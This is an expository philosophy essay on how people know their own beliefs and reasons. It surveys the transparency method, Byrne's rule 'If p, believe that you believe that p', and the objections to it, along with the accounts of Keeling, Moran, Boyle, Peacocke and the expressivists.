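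Child's account is about present grounds. Keeling says the same about her own version, which tells a person what her reasons are now, not why she first formed the attitude. This fits a causal view of reasons, as long as the relevant cause is what sustains the belief. In her later paper, she describes a causal view on which a belief rests on whatever originally caused it, even if the person has forgotten it. On that view, Jeanne's father's remark would still be her reason, and the procedure would give her the wrong answer. Keeling finds it more plausible that the reason is what sustains the belief now, and this does seem closer to what people are asking when they ask why someone believes something. If Jeanne learned that her father had been joking, her confidence would not change, because she no longer relies on what he said.

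People often keep a belief after forgetting their original grounds for it. Many people who believe that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066 would say "I don't know" if asked why they believe it. Keeling suggests that such a person usually still has a reason, which is that she remembers having had evidence for the date. On Keeling's account, she says "I don't know" because she and her listener both take this reason for granted, and the listener wants to hear what the evidence was. If so, she still knows her present reason even though she has forgotten her original grounds.

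Judging what was a good reason for a past action can mislead someone about their own reason for it. Suppose a colleague asks the woman why she caught the 18.00 train last Tuesday. If she asks herself what reason there was to catch it, she may answer that it got her home for dinner. But perhaps she caught it because a friend was on board. As with past beliefs, she has to remember what she had in mind.

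### Which question should someone ask?

According to *The transparency method and knowing our reasons*, anyone who extends the transparency method to reasons has to say which question about the world the person answers. The article proposes "What are good reasons for believing that q?", where q is what the person believes. Keeling calls the resulting procedure the reasons transparency method. To learn her motivating reason for an attitude, a person considers what normative reasons there are for having it. When she concludes that something is a normative reason, she can say that it is her motivating reason. For example, when someone asks her why she believes that it will rain, she considers what justifies believing this, concludes that the grey clouds do, and replies that her reason is that there are grey clouds.

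This closely resembles the middle part of Child's account, where Jeanne asks what reason there is to believe that the Socialists will win. Keeling requires any such account to explain how a person knows that something is her reason. A person could cite the clouds as a justification, and even express what moves her in doing so, without having any thought about her own reasons, so this isn't enough. The account must also cover the open question "why?". Ryan Cox has proposed that a person learns whether a particular consideration is her reason by asking whether to treat it as a reason. This would help Jeanne if her friend asked "Is it because they won Paris?" But her friend only asked why, and Jeanne had to come up with the Paris result herself.

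Keeling compares her method with one she develops from a remark by Matthew Boyle. In *'Making up Your Mind' and the Activity of Reason* (2011), Boyle argues against what he calls the Process Theory, which holds that people exercise control over their beliefs only when they consciously deliberate and reach a judgement that changes what they believe. Boyle thinks that a rational creature's beliefs are themselves "acts of reason", whether or not they began with deliberation. If he is right, Jeanne is exercising her reason in holding her belief now, rather than simply retaining the result of a judgement she made last spring.

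In the passage Keeling quotes, Boyle says that someone who reasons "P, so Q" is normally in a position to know that she believes Q and something about why. She believes Q because she believes P and believes that P shows that Q. Boyle says she normally needs no further grounds for knowing this. If Jeanne reasons "They won Paris, so they will win the presidency", she can say why she expects them to win without relying on the premise that she is a rational person whose beliefs tend to follow her arguments.

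Quassim Cassam objects that judging what is a good reason for a belief may not tell someone why she holds it, in the sense that matters most. He describes Oliver, a gullible man who believes that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job. Oliver can recite his reasoning, but in Cassam's view his gullibility explains why such a poor argument appeals to him. Keeling replies that we treat people's reasons as real explanations all the time, for instance when we want to know whether someone acted morally or has a justified belief. We may learn something from hearing that Julia is generally fond of cats, but also from hearing that she crossed the road because there was a cat on the other side. And gullibility alone doesn't explain how the conspiracy theory looks sensible to Oliver. Keeling's reply seems right, though Cassam's example shows that a person can know her reasons and still miss an important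 part of the explanation.

Boyle's remark is about someone who has just reasoned her way to a belief, so Keeling has to extend it to beliefs that people already hold. In her version, someone asked why she believes it will rain reopens the question of whether it will. If she concludes "There are grey clouds, so it will rain", she says that the clouds are her reason. For an intention, she would consider whether the action is to be done, and for a desire, whether the thing is desirable. Keeling allows that the conclusion need not be the person's final verdict. If someone decides to get a Bakewell tart because it is delicious, that is her reason even if she thinks she shouldn't get it, since she had one yesterday and there is celery in the fridge.

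She accepts that this method might provide knowledge, but she doubts that people use it, for three reasons. First, if people reopened the question whenever someone asked them why they believed something, they would sometimes change their minds and answer "No, that's wrong, I don't believe it", but people rarely answer that way. Second, a person can settle whether it will rain without going through any reasons, and might then just reply "Yes, I believe that it will rain", which doesn't answer the question why. Third, the method is roundabout, and people tend to think in the simplest way available.

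Keeling's own method avoids these problems. A person who looks for good reasons to believe that it will rain is not reconsidering whether it will, so she has no particular occasion to change her mind. She will either give a reason or admit that she can't find one. She also has less to do. Keeling compares this to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one.

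The argument about leaving out reasons is the strongest of the three, because someone really can answer "Will it rain?" with a bare "yes". The argument about changing one's mind is less certain. If nothing has happened since the person formed her belief, she will probably reach the same conclusion again, and people sometimes say "Now that you ask, I'm not so sure". The appeal to simplicity supports a claim about which method people use, but it doesn't show that the method is accurate, since Kahneman's substitutions are well known to cause mistakes. To explain why the answers are usually right, Keeling has to add that the considerations that already move us tend to come to mind most easily.

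Leite earlier described a person as looking outward to "whether and why" she should hold a belief. Keeling says this conflates the two methods, which can give different results. Suppose Jeanne heard yesterday that the Socialist candidate had withdrawn, but has not yet thought about what this means for the election. Her friend sees her planning a victory party and asks why she thinks the Socialists will win. If Jeanne reconsiders whether they will win, she may remember the withdrawal and give up her belief, and her friend will not learn why she was planning the party. If she considers only what good reasons there are to expect a victory, she will say that the Socialists won Paris. This correctly answers her friend's question, but she may go on planning the party.

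## Is the step from "p" to "I believe that p" a sound inference?

Jeanne moves from "The Socialists will win", a claim about an election, to "I believe that the Socialists will win", a claim about herself. To support the first claim, she could mention Paris or the opinion polls. Neither is evidence about what she believes, and she would find it odd if her brother studied the polls to work out her opinions. What entitles her to the second claim once she has accepted the first? Philosophers call this the puzzle of transparency.

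Neta, in *The Puzzle of Transparency*, quotes Moran's version of the question, which is what right I have to think that reflecting on the reasons in favour of p has anything to do with what I actually believe about p. Replying that the answer is usually true isn't enough, since a lucky guess can also be true. Extra facts about a person would sometimes help. If it is raining and Jeanne is standing in it, she very probably believes that it is raining. But *Byrne on transparent introspection* notes that the appeal of Evans's idea doesn't depend on such facts. Jeanne can say what she thinks about the election without knowing where she is standing.

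### Byrne's rule

Byrne and Boyle (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, take opposite sides on the puzzle in a pair of papers. Alex Byrne thinks that the step is an inference and that people gain knowledge by making it. Evans explained how someone might conclude that there will be a third world war, but not what she does next. Byrne's answer is that she infers that she believes there will be a war from the single premise that there will be one. He states this as a rule, which he calls BEL:

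> If p, believe that you believe that p.

Byrne admits that the step from "p" to "I believe that p" looks like a terrible inference. It isn't deductively valid, because the premise can be true while the conclusion is false. Wilde died in Paris, for example, but plenty of people have no belief about where he died. The step isn't inductively strong either. Dark grey skies make it likely that it will rain soon, but Wilde's having died in Paris doesn't make it likely that any particular person believes he did. Byrne takes the problem from André Gallois, who wrote in 1996 that the step "does not fit any standard pattern of good inference".

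Byrne calls BEL self-verifying because anyone who follows it ends up with a true belief about what she believes. To follow BEL, a person has to recognise that p, and nobody can recognise that p, for example that Wilde died in Paris, without believing it. Byrne compares BEL with an ordinary rule, "If the doorbell rings, believe that there is someone at the door". Mrs Hudson follows this rule when she believes that someone is there because she recognises that the doorbell is ringing, but she may still be wrong, since the bell may be faulty.

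The rule also works when the person is wrong about the world. Suppose a man misremembers where Wilde died:

1. He asks himself where Wilde died.
2. He answers that Wilde died in London, which is false.
3. He concludes "I believe that Wilde died in London", which is true.

In Byrne's terms, this man has only tried to follow BEL, because nobody can recognise something that isn't so. But he relied on the premise that Wilde died in London, and he couldn't have done that without believing it. For this reason Byrne calls BEL *strongly* self-verifying. A similar rule for knowledge would not be strongly self-verifying, because if the man had concluded "I know that Wilde died in London", he would have been wrong, since nobody can know something false. Byrne mentions a small exception for BEL. Inference takes time, so in principle the man could lose his belief about Wilde before he reached the conclusion.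 Byrne ignores this because the reasoning is as short as reasoning can be.

### From a true belief to knowledge

The man's conclusion is true, but he reached it from a false premise, and many philosophers think nobody can gain knowledge that way. They draw this lesson from Gettier cases, in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. For example, a woman may read the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. She relies on the false assumption that the clock is working, and she doesn't know what time it is. Byrne sharpens the difficulty with an example from Gallois, in which someone believes he will meet a beautiful stranger because his fortune-teller said so. Even if his belief is false and unjustified, he can surely know that he has it.

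Byrne suggests instead that people in Gettier cases lack knowledge because their beliefs are not "safe", meaning that they could easily have been false. If the woman had looked at the clock ten minutes later, she would have been wrong about the time. But if the man who was wrong about where Wilde died had misremembered differently and answered "Berlin", he would have correctly concluded that he believed Wilde died in Berlin. His conclusion changes with his premise, so it is safe even though the premise is false.

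Byrne doesn't claim that this proves the man has knowledge, because he thinks knowledge requires more than safety. Someone who accepts a difficult theorem on a whim has a belief that could not have been false, but she doesn't know that the theorem is true. His case for knowledge depends on who has the burden of proof. He thinks BEL describes the main way in which people already form beliefs about their own beliefs, and he says we should assume that this method gives them knowledge unless there is a compelling reason to think it can't. Self-verification and safety only help him answer objections, so his argument relies heavily on the claim that people reason this way.

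He supports that claim by arguing that using a strongly self-verifying rule would explain why people know their own beliefs better than other people's. The rule also works only for oneself. If Keeling inferred from "It will be sunny" that Lizzy believes it will be sunny, she would be wrong, because Lizzy has heard the forecast. And BEL requires no inner scanner. Byrne adds that nobody seems to be self-blind in Shoemaker's sense, as we should expect if self-knowledge needs only ordinary rationality.

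Gallois tried to defend the step differently, by arguing that people would be deeply irrational without it. He imagines a creationist who comes to accept the theory of evolution but has never ascribed either belief to himself. Gallois says the man can't remember that yesterday he *believed* life was six thousand years old, so he will remember that yesterday life *was* six thousand years old, which contradicts what he believes now. Byrne replies that people lose the old belief when they change their minds, so the man would change his mind without noticing. This reply seems right, and Byrne adds that Gallois's argument would in any case show only that the step keeps people rational, not that it gives them knowledge.

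### A "mad" inference

Matthew Boyle objects that Byrne portrays people as drawing a "mad" inference. Anyone who thinks for a moment can see that Wilde's having died in Paris is no evidence that she believes he did. If she still bases her self-ascription on it, she is relying on something she can see is no reason for it. Boyle thinks she was already tacitly aware of her belief and the step only makes this awareness explicit.

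Conlan and colleagues develop the objection in their review of Byrne's 2018 book, *Transparency and Self-Knowledge*. They say that someone who infers one thing from another bases the new belief on the old one, and that the new belief is knowledge only if she is not irrational in basing it on the old one. So if she has to be irrational to follow BEL, her conclusion is not knowledge, however safe it is.

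An example from Laurence BonJour shows why reliability may not be enough. A clairvoyant has a completely reliable power to discern distant facts but no idea that he has it. His beliefs come to him without any apparent source, and from his point of view it would be an accident if they were true. BonJour concludes that it isn't rational for him to hold them. A person who uses BEL may be in no better position. Arguably she is worse off, since she has a bad reason for her belief and the clairvoyant has none.

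According to *Transparency and Self Knowledge*, a review of Byrne's book of the same title, Byrne accepts that people who use BEL have inadequate evidence for their conclusions. He answers that some knowledge doesn't rest on evidence, and that other philosophers, including Davidson, have thought self-knowledge is like this. He also denies that a person's knowledge must be "demolished" when she notices how poor her evidence is, since she can recognise that the inference is good in another sense, because people gain knowledge by making it.

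The reviewer objects that having no evidence is different from inferring something from grounds that don't support it. This seems right. For example, someone who knows without evidence that she is in pain has not inferred it from an irrelevant fact, such as the weather.

Byrne's point about reflection is more promising, but it leads to circular reasoning. Suppose a woman reasons that people who use BEL always reach true conclusions, that she has just used it on the question of where Wilde died, and so that she really does believe he died in Paris. To know that she has just used BEL, she has to know that she judged that Wilde died in Paris, which is almost exactly what she was trying to find out. The reviewer makes a related point about the suggestion that her evidence is her acceptance that Wilde died in Paris, rather than his death there. Her acceptance would be excellent evidence, but she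 would already have to know her own mind to have it.

Neta objects that the step isn't normally an inference. He doesn't object to the false premises, and he grants that a belief can be knowledge if someone forms it in a way that she knows in advance to be completely reliable. He imagines a logician who, by some quirk, proves a new theorem whenever she accepts that she sees something green. All her theorems are true, and she can know this in advance, but she doesn't infer them from what she sees. Following Paul Boghossian, Neta says that to make an inference a person must take her premise to support her conclusion. A rational person could take Wilde's death in Paris to support "I believe that Wilde died in Paris" only if she thought that it couldn't have happened without her believing it, and hardly anyone thinks this about anything.

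Byrne's *Comment on Matt Boyle's Transparency and Reflection* (2025) contains a possible reply to Neta. Byrne accepts that someone who infers must do more than move blindly from premise to conclusion, but he doubts that this requires her to be aware that the premise supports the conclusion. Young children seem to draw inferences before they have any thoughts about what supports what. If Byrne is right, the step could still count as an inference, although an adult who thought about it would still find that she had no good reason for her conclusion.

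Byrne could avoid some of this criticism by giving up the word "inference", and Conlan and colleagues consider two ways of doing so. He might say that people simply pass from one belief to the other without basing the second on the first. But the most likely explanation for their doing this is a special mechanism in the mind, which Byrne hoped to do without. Or he might say that people follow BEL as a rule but not as a rule of inference. But people can't usually form beliefs at will. A judge can tell jurors to return a guilty verdict if the evidence seems to them clearly incriminating, and they can choose whether to obey. If she tells them to believe the defendant is guilty under the same condition, they have nothing left to choose, because a rational juror will already believe it. With BEL, the fact in the "if" clause usually isn't evidence for the belief the rule tells people to form. Conlan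 and colleagues doubt that anyone could follow a rule like that without making an inference.

### Do people follow the rule?

Byrne's argument for knowledge assumes that people use BEL, and Conlan, Merlo and Wright complain in their review that he does little to show this. In the published version, *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), they argue that people don't use BEL. They say that Proxima Centauri either has more than two planets or it doesn't, and whichever is true, BEL requires everyone to believe that they believe it. But people with no evidence about the number of planets don't believe that they believe either, and they don't feel that they are breaking a rule. The reviewers think this objection is "lethal" if it is correct.

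The objection seems weaker than that. Mrs Hudson doesn't think she has broken a rule if the doorbell rings while she is out, and it would be strange to conclude from such cases that she never follows the doorbell rule. On Byrne's definition, she follows it on a particular occasion if she forms the belief because she recognises that the bell is ringing. Conlan and colleagues reply to a similar defence. They argue that if the rule applies only when someone has recognised that p, she must keep track of what she has recognised, which already requires knowing a good deal about her own mind. But Mrs Hudson only has to hear the bell, not notice that she has recognised something.

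They have a better objection about people who have already made up their minds. When someone asks Jeanne whether she believes that the French Revolution started in 1789, she doesn't investigate eighteenth-century France. Byrne answers that she remembers the date, which is still a fact about the world, and applies BEL to that. This answer works for things people have learned and remembered, but Conlan and colleagues describe a mother who is convinced her son is innocent although someone caught him stealing. She never investigated the matter and has no result to remember, yet she can say what she believes as easily as anyone.

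Byrne could say that she asks herself whether her son is innocent, answers "yes", and applies BEL. Conlan and colleagues think this would make the transparency a sham, because she really attends to the opinion she already has, not to anything bearing on her son's guilt. That may be too strong, since she could be thinking only about her son, even if she does so badly. But the example shows that a person's answer to a question about the world may come straight from the belief she is trying to discover. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, has the opposite worry, that considering the question may create a belief.

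People also know when they have no view, and BEL doesn't cover this, so Byrne adds another rule. Under this rule, anyone who is badly placed to know whether something is true concludes that she doesn't believe it. Someone who is far from New Delhi and has seen no news from there can use it to conclude that she has no belief about whether it is raining there. Unlike BEL, this rule can lead her to a false conclusion, because she may have read a weather report and forgotten reading it. Conlan and colleagues find it implausible that people's knowledge of what they don't believe is less secure than their knowledge of what they do believe. Byrne welcomes this result, and he may be right to, because people sometimes insist that they have no idea about something and then find that they had an answer.

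### Intentions and reasons

Byrne wants to extend the same pattern to other mental states, and in his exchange with Boyle he says that his account of belief would be in doubt if he couldn't. For intentions, he proposes that people infer "I intend to go to the party" from "I will go to the party". This inference needs a restriction, because a student who has skipped every lecture may think "I am going to fail this exam" without intending to fail, and someone who plans to run a marathon may know that she will wear down her shoes without intending to. Byrne's solution is that a person doesn't draw the conclusion if she thinks her belief about what she will do rests on good evidence. The student has such evidence, whereas someone who has just decided to go to a party doesn't base her expectation of going on evidence.

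Boyle objects that the step is justified only if "I will go" expresses a decision, and he thinks that someone who means it this way is already implicitly aware of her intention. Byrne disagrees. A woman who has decided to go shopping will plan how to get there, and one who expects her husband to force her to go at gunpoint will think about it very differently. This shows that the two beliefs affect the women's other thoughts and actions differently, but not that either woman is aware of having decided anything.

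Byrne is right about that. But his restriction raises a problem, because it requires the person to have a view about what her belief is based on. The student has to think that she bases her expectation of failing on the lectures she missed. This is a view about her own reasons, so Byrne's account of intention depends on an account of how people know why they believe things.

Neta argues that Byrne can't extend his rule to explain how people know their reasons for belief. The obvious extension would be to infer "I believe that the Socialists will win on the grounds that they won Paris" from "Their winning Paris indicates that they will win". But someone could accept the premise and think that other evidence outweighs the Paris result, in which case she might not believe that they will win. Byrne could add that nothing outweighs it, but she might still find the evidence too weak to settle the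 matter. He could require that the evidence be conclusive, but people know why they believe things even when they don't regard their evidence as conclusive. Neta also considers appealing to everything that a person knows about the matter. If this evidence only *permits* her to believe that the Socialists will win, she may not believe it. Byrne could require that the evidence *oblige* her to believe it, but people can know their reasons without thinking that their evidence obliges them to believe anything.

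Jeanne can't accept that the Socialists will win without believing it, but she can accept that the Paris result is a good reason without its being her reason. Child's extension of the model therefore can't rely on self-verification instead of his claim about what she is disposed to infer.

### A premise about an inner utterance

In 2019 another proposal appeared, which keeps the step from "p" to "I believe that p" but supports it with different premises. On this view, making a judgement is like making an assertion silently. When a woman judges that Wilde died in Paris, she thinks a sentence with that meaning, much as she might have said it aloud. She can then think about that inner utterance, and the following argument justifies what she says about herself:

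1. *That* is a sincere assertion that Wilde died in Paris.
2. The person who made that utterance is the person who is making this one, and I am the person who is making this one.
3. So I sincerely assert that Wilde died in Paris.
4. Anyone who sincerely asserts something believes it.
5. So I believe that Wilde died in Paris.

"That" refers to her inner utterance, not to Wilde's death. Unlike Byrne's inference, the argument has premises that support its conclusion. She doesn't have to go through it in her head, as long as she has justified beliefs in its premises. People often have beliefs of this sort without thinking about them. Someone who reads "the apple" aloud pronounces the first word "thee", and presumably believes this is how to say it there, but she doesn't think about it as she reads.

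The obvious worry is that this brings inner observation back. Evans wanted to explain how a person can know her beliefs by thinking about the world, but the first premise is about something in her own mind. The proposal's defence is that people can understand their own utterances without observing them. Lizzy has to hear Keeling say "It will be sunny" to understand it, but Keeling understands the words as she says them, without needing to listen to herself. The same should be true when she only thinks them.

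The other parts of the premises get similar treatment. In conversation, people may assume that a speaker is sincere unless they notice signs that she isn't, and the woman may assume the same about her own inner utterance. She may also assume that both utterances are hers, because people can reason only if they treat their thoughts as coming from a single thinker. Some people with mental disorders feel that someone else's thoughts are in their minds, and this seriously interferes with their reasoning.

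This defence shows that she needn't listen to an inner voice, but the first premise also requires her to know that she *asserted* that Wilde died in Paris. She could have thought the same words, and understood them just as well, while imagining a scene in a novel or supposing for the sake of argument that he died there. Assuming that a speaker is sincere doesn't help, because someone who is only supposing something isn't being insincere. So she needs some way of knowing that her thought was a judgement. If she knows this by noticing what kind of thought it was, she is observing her own mind after all. If she knows it in some other way, she already knows most of what the argument was supposed to establish, and the proposal doesn't explain how.

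## If the step is not an inference, what makes its result knowledge?

Someone who knows a fact has usually either observed it or inferred it from something else. Blackwood (2020), in *Expressivism, self-knowledge, and rational agency*, sets out Paul Boghossian's argument that knowledge of one's own thoughts doesn't seem to come from either observation or inference. A man sitting quietly can think that even great philosophers make mistakes and know at once what he has thought, although he has done nothing he could infer it from. The remaining possibility is that his knowledge rests on nothing. Someone may know "I am here now" in this way, without evidence, because nobody can think it and be wrong. But people are sometimes wrong about their own minds, and Boghossian could not see what separates the times they are right from the times they are wrong, other than having the right evidence.

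Richard Moran, Matthew Boyle and Antonia Peacocke each try to explain how Jeanne can know what she believes about the election without evidence about herself. Expressivists, including Blackwood, think she can speak about her beliefs with authority even if she has no such knowledge.

### Moran: what I believe is mine to settle

A patient in therapy may wonder what she feels about her father. Moran calls her question theoretical if she wants to discover a fact about herself, and deliberative if she is unsure what *to* feel and will resolve this by making up her mind. When Jeanne's friend asks whether she believes that the Socialists will win, Jeanne normally treats the question as deliberative, and answers it by thinking about the election and reaching a view.

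Moran's argument that she may treat this view as her belief goes roughly as follows:

1. Jeanne considers the reasons for and against expecting a Socialist victory, and concludes that the Socialists will win.
2. In deliberating, she has to assume that her conclusion settles what she believes.
3. If the assumption is true in this case, she is entitled to rely on it.
4. So she is entitled to say that she believes the Socialists will win.

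Moran defends the second step by arguing that a person is no longer deliberating if she regards it as an open question whether her thinking about reasons will determine what she believes. He compares her to someone who flips a coin to settle a question and then flips it again "to make sure". The first flip provided no information and settled the question only because the person let it. Similarly, if Jeanne concludes that the Socialists will win and then looks for signs that she really believes it, she has reopened a question she had closed.

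Moran accepts that people's deliberation often fails to determine what they believe, and says they can then "lose the right" to assume that it does. In *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief*, Peacocke argues that this makes it hard for Moran to explain why people have authority about their beliefs in general. Jeanne may have talked herself into a conclusion that won't last. A friend who knows her well might see this, but Jeanne can't take it into account while she deliberates, because she has to assume that her thinking settles what she believes. Peacocke concludes that this assumption will be a handicap most of the time. That goes beyond what Moran admits, since failures can be common without outnumbering successes. Still, if failures are common, Moran needs to explain why Jeanne's friend should defer to her when neither of them can tell whether her deliberation has worked.

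Peacocke has another objection, about reasons. Moran says that Jeanne assumes *her considerations* for and against a Socialist victory determine what she believes. To apply this assumption, she apparently has to know what her considerations are, so Moran would be using her knowledge of her reasons to explain her knowledge of her belief. Peacocke suggests that Jeanne might know her considerations by asking what in fact supports the prediction, much as Child and Keeling propose. But she would then be moving from "Their winning Paris supports it" to "I take their winning Paris to support it", and we would have to ask what entitles her to that step. Moran could say that she only has to weigh the considerations, not identify them as hers. Peacocke replies that it is then unclear how an assumption about them helps her to know anything about herself.

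Tyler Burge has also tried to derive an entitlement from what reasoning requires. He argues that people can criticise their own reasoning only if they are entitled to their judgements about their own beliefs and these judgements are mostly true. Blackwood objects that this shows only that the judgements must be true for such criticism to be possible, not how they come to be true. A similar objection applies to Moran. Perhaps Jeanne can't deliberate without assuming that her deliberation is effective, but her need for the assumption doesn't make it true.

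### Boyle: believing already involves awareness

Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, imagines an expert on international affairs who says she believes there will be a third world war. Asked how she knows that she believes this, she replies that she has just judged that there will be a war, and that people's judgements are usually good evidence of what they believe. Boyle would want to speak to "the believer herself", not her biographer, if someone talked like this. The expert has treated her belief as a fact about a person she happens to know well.

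In 2011 Boyle argued that believing something and knowing that one believes it are two aspects of a single state. If so, Jeanne needs no evidence for "I believe that the Socialists will win", because she could not have the belief without knowing that she has it. Boyle concludes that philosophers shouldn't look for a means by which people find out what they believe.

Peacocke objects that people sometimes discover, to their surprise, that they have a belief they had not known about even tacitly. A woman may realise at forty that she has always thought her brother cleverer than she is. Boyle has to say that she knew all along that she believed this, and he holds that when a belief is not consciously accessible, the knowledge of it is equally inaccessible. This is consistent, but it counts as knowledge a good deal that we would ordinarily call ignorance.

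In his 2024 book *Transparency and Reflection*, Boyle draws on Jean-Paul Sartre to divide his account into two parts, implicit awareness and the reflection that makes it explicit. In an example adapted from Sartre, a man is fiddling with his cigarettes when someone asks what he is doing. "I am counting my cigarettes," he says at once. He had been thinking about the cigarettes and not about himself, yet he seems to have been aware of what he was doing before anyone asked. This is implicit awareness, and Boyle thinks that people have it of their beliefs too. Once Jeanne has concluded that the Socialists will win, she treats the question as closed and starts planning her party, and in doing this she is implicitly aware of believing that they will win. When her friend asks what she believes, she reflects and makes that awareness explicit.

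Boyle can therefore say that her prior awareness of her belief, rather than anything about the election, justifies her self-ascription. He also holds that this implicit awareness doesn't require the concept of belief. A young child can treat a question as closed before she can think about anyone's beliefs, including her own, so reflection is a later accomplishment.

Roessler admires most of this but thinks it leads to a dilemma. If implicit awareness is already knowledge that one believes something, then anyone who has it must have the concept of belief, since a person can't know that she believes something without understanding what believing is. But Boyle says that she may lack the concept. If implicit awareness is something less than this knowledge, then Jeanne first knows that she believes the Socialists will win when she reflects, and she bases this knowledge on her awareness. The expert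 could then give a good answer when asked how she knows, by saying that she was implicitly aware of her belief and that this awareness justifies her in ascribing it to herself. She would be back to explaining how she has access to her belief, which Boyle wanted to avoid.

Roessler suggests a way out, borrowed from Michael Dummett. Someone who always uses "I" and "me" correctly but has never studied grammar might have an implicit grasp of the concepts of nominative and accusative. In the same way, a child who treats questions as closed might have an implicit grasp of the concept of belief, and so might know implicitly that she believes something. But Roessler doubts Boyle would accept this, because Boyle thinks people use their implicit awareness to *form* concepts such as belief.

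Roessler's own proposal, which he calls modest reflectivism, is that being implicitly aware of believing something is just being able to say straight away, without having to find out, that one believes it. The man with the cigarettes has formed an intention to count them, and he only has to put it into words to answer the question. He already has the concepts he needs, so it is natural to say that he knew what he was doing before anyone asked. On this proposal, reflection draws on abilities that are part of being able to judge at all.

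Boyle resists such proposals because they seem to demand too much of thinkers. A child who wonders whether there are biscuits in the tin is asking only about the tin. She may find reasons to think that there are, and answer the question, without thinking about believing. Similarly, Boyle says, someone can ask whether to do something without thinking about herself as the one who will do it.

Roessler replies to the practical case by imagining a group of travellers with a flat tyre in a foreign country. They may begin by asking "What to do?", but they can't get far without considering who can do what, such as who is good at changing tyres and who has a phone. In the case of belief, he considers what happens if the child can't see into the tin and has nothing else to go on. A competent thinker in her place would conclude "I can't tell". Roessler argues that no thought about the tin alone would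 do instead, because the question of whether it contains biscuits has an answer, and there may well be evidence that she hasn't got.

His argument is persuasive for adults, who often have to decide whether they know enough to stop looking. It is less persuasive for the child, who could respond sensibly to her ignorance by shaking the tin, without thinking that she is ignorant. Roessler might say that she is not yet a competent thinker, but then he and Boyle may disagree more about what counts as competent than about children.

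### Peacocke: one act that is both judgement and self-ascription

Peacocke agrees with Boyle that a person doesn't move from "p" to "I believe that p", but she thinks he hasn't explained how a belief and the knowledge of it could be the same state. She argues instead that a single *act* can be both a judgement about the world and a self-ascription. In *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief*, she illustrates how this can happen with a writer who needs something for the actress Lupita Nyong'o to say when the actor Idris Elba pays her a compliment. "You flatter me!" comes to mind. Because the writer set out to find lines for Lupita, she takes the sentence as something Lupita could say as soon as she thinks of it, without deciding this in a further step. Peacocke calls this an embedded mental action, which is an intentional act of one type that also belongs to another type because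 of how the person conceived of its content beforehand.

When Jeanne's friend asks what she believes about the election, Jeanne does the following:

1. She sets out to say what she believes about who will win.
2. In order to do this, she sets out to judge who will win, and already takes whatever she is going to judge to be something she believes.
3. She judges that the Socialists will win, and in doing so also judges that she believes they will win.

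Peacocke argues that this self-ascription is bound to be true, because nobody can judge that something is so without believing it at least for that moment. The belief may be brief. A traveller glances at her boarding pass, sees "34B" and starts walking towards gate 34B, but a moment later realises that 34B is her seat and her gate is 11B. She set off towards gate 34B because she did believe it was her gate.

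To explain why the self-ascription counts as knowledge, Peacocke starts with what Jeanne is aware of doing. Peacocke follows Elizabeth Anscombe in holding that people who do something intentionally know that they are doing it. If someone asks Jeanne why she is plotting against a rival, and she sincerely answers that she didn't know she was, then she wasn't plotting intentionally. So if Jeanne intentionally judges that the Socialists will win, she is aware of doing this sort of thing rather than another, such as supposing it for the sake of argument. She doesn't need to notice what kind of thought has passed through her mind. The proposal about inner utterances lacked this explanation of how a person knows she has made a judgement.

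Jeanne also has the concept of belief, and part of having it is understanding that she has to judge, not merely suppose, to say what she believes. Peacocke imagines a man called Erraticus who doesn't understand this. When asked what he believes, he sometimes supposes something for the sake of argument and announces "I believe that". If he happened to make a judgement instead, he still wouldn't know what he believed, because he doesn't have the concept. Jeanne is also conscious of *what* she is judging, and she can't mistake someone else's belief for her own because she doesn't have to identify anyone as the believer. Peacocke adds that nobody can use the method without meeting all these conditions, so a user's self-ascription can't be true merely by luck, as the belief based on a stopped clock was.

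Even if all this is right, it covers only what Jeanne believes at the moment she judges. Her friend wants to know about a more lasting belief, such as what Jeanne has been expecting while planning her party. Peacocke accepts that the method can go wrong about lasting beliefs and that knowledge of them may require a further warrant, which she doesn't describe. This is a large concession, since most of the beliefs people ask one another about are lasting.

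The method also requires Jeanne to be thinking about what she believes *before* she judges, but people often judge first. Keeling might look at the sky and think "It's going to be sunny", and a second later Lizzy might ask whether she really thinks so. Keeling could judge the matter again with the question in mind, and Peacocke allows that a judgement can express a belief that someone already has. But it seems more natural to say that Keeling already knew what she thought and didn't need to judge again. Boyle's account fits this case better.

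### Expressive accounts: nothing to justify

Blackwood extends to belief Wittgenstein's idea that "I am in pain" can take the place of a cry. Someone who cries out needs no evidence that he is in pain, and neither does someone who says so. On his view, someone who says "I believe that it will rain" typically expresses the same belief as someone who says "It will rain". From this he explains why such statements are reliable:

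1. "I believe that it will rain" is true if the speaker believes that it will rain.
2. In saying it, she expresses her belief that it will rain.
3. If she is sincere, she has the belief that she expresses.
4. So if she is sincere, what she says is true.

She doesn't need any beliefs about her own mind for this. Blackwood accepts that the sentence is about the speaker, but he thinks that what it means differs from what a person expresses by saying it. He isn't defending the Presentational View, which Moran rejects.

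He compares this with promising. Someone who says "I promise to come" in the right circumstances does promise, so what she says is true, but nobody credits her with detecting her promise. She can't make it true by saying so that she promised last week or that her sister promises, just as her authority about beliefs covers only her own present ones. The comparison is limited, though, because an insincere promise is still a promise, whereas someone who insincerely says that she believes it will rain has said something false. Saying the words creates a promise but not a belief, so the speaker's authority about her belief depends entirely on her sincerity.

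An expressivist can then argue that Evans conflated two claims. Ascriptive transparency is the claim that a person is entitled to *say* "I think it will rain" after considering only the sky. Doxastic transparency is the claim that she is entitled to base her *belief* that she believes it will rain on the sky alone. Evans's remark about answering someone who asks whether there will be a third world war supports the claim about what people may say. In his general formula, about getting into a position to answer whether one believes that p, he makes the claim about belief.

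To get from one claim to the other, Evans needs to assume that a person who says "I think it will rain" is expressing a belief about herself. That assumption is false if she is expressing her belief about the weather. In that case, the sky is a good enough basis for what she says because it is a good basis for the belief she expresses. She hasn't inferred anything about her mind from the clouds, so nobody has to explain what entitles her to such an inference. The same is true of wishes. "I wish you would come to my party" and "Come to my party!" express the same wish, although only the first mentions it.

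People sometimes use these sentences to report on themselves, as Kate would if she repeated what her therapist had told her about her mother. She would be relying on his word, not on anything her mother had done. An expressivist can accept this, since facts about the world outside a person's mind no longer seem enough to support what she says when she is reporting on herself.

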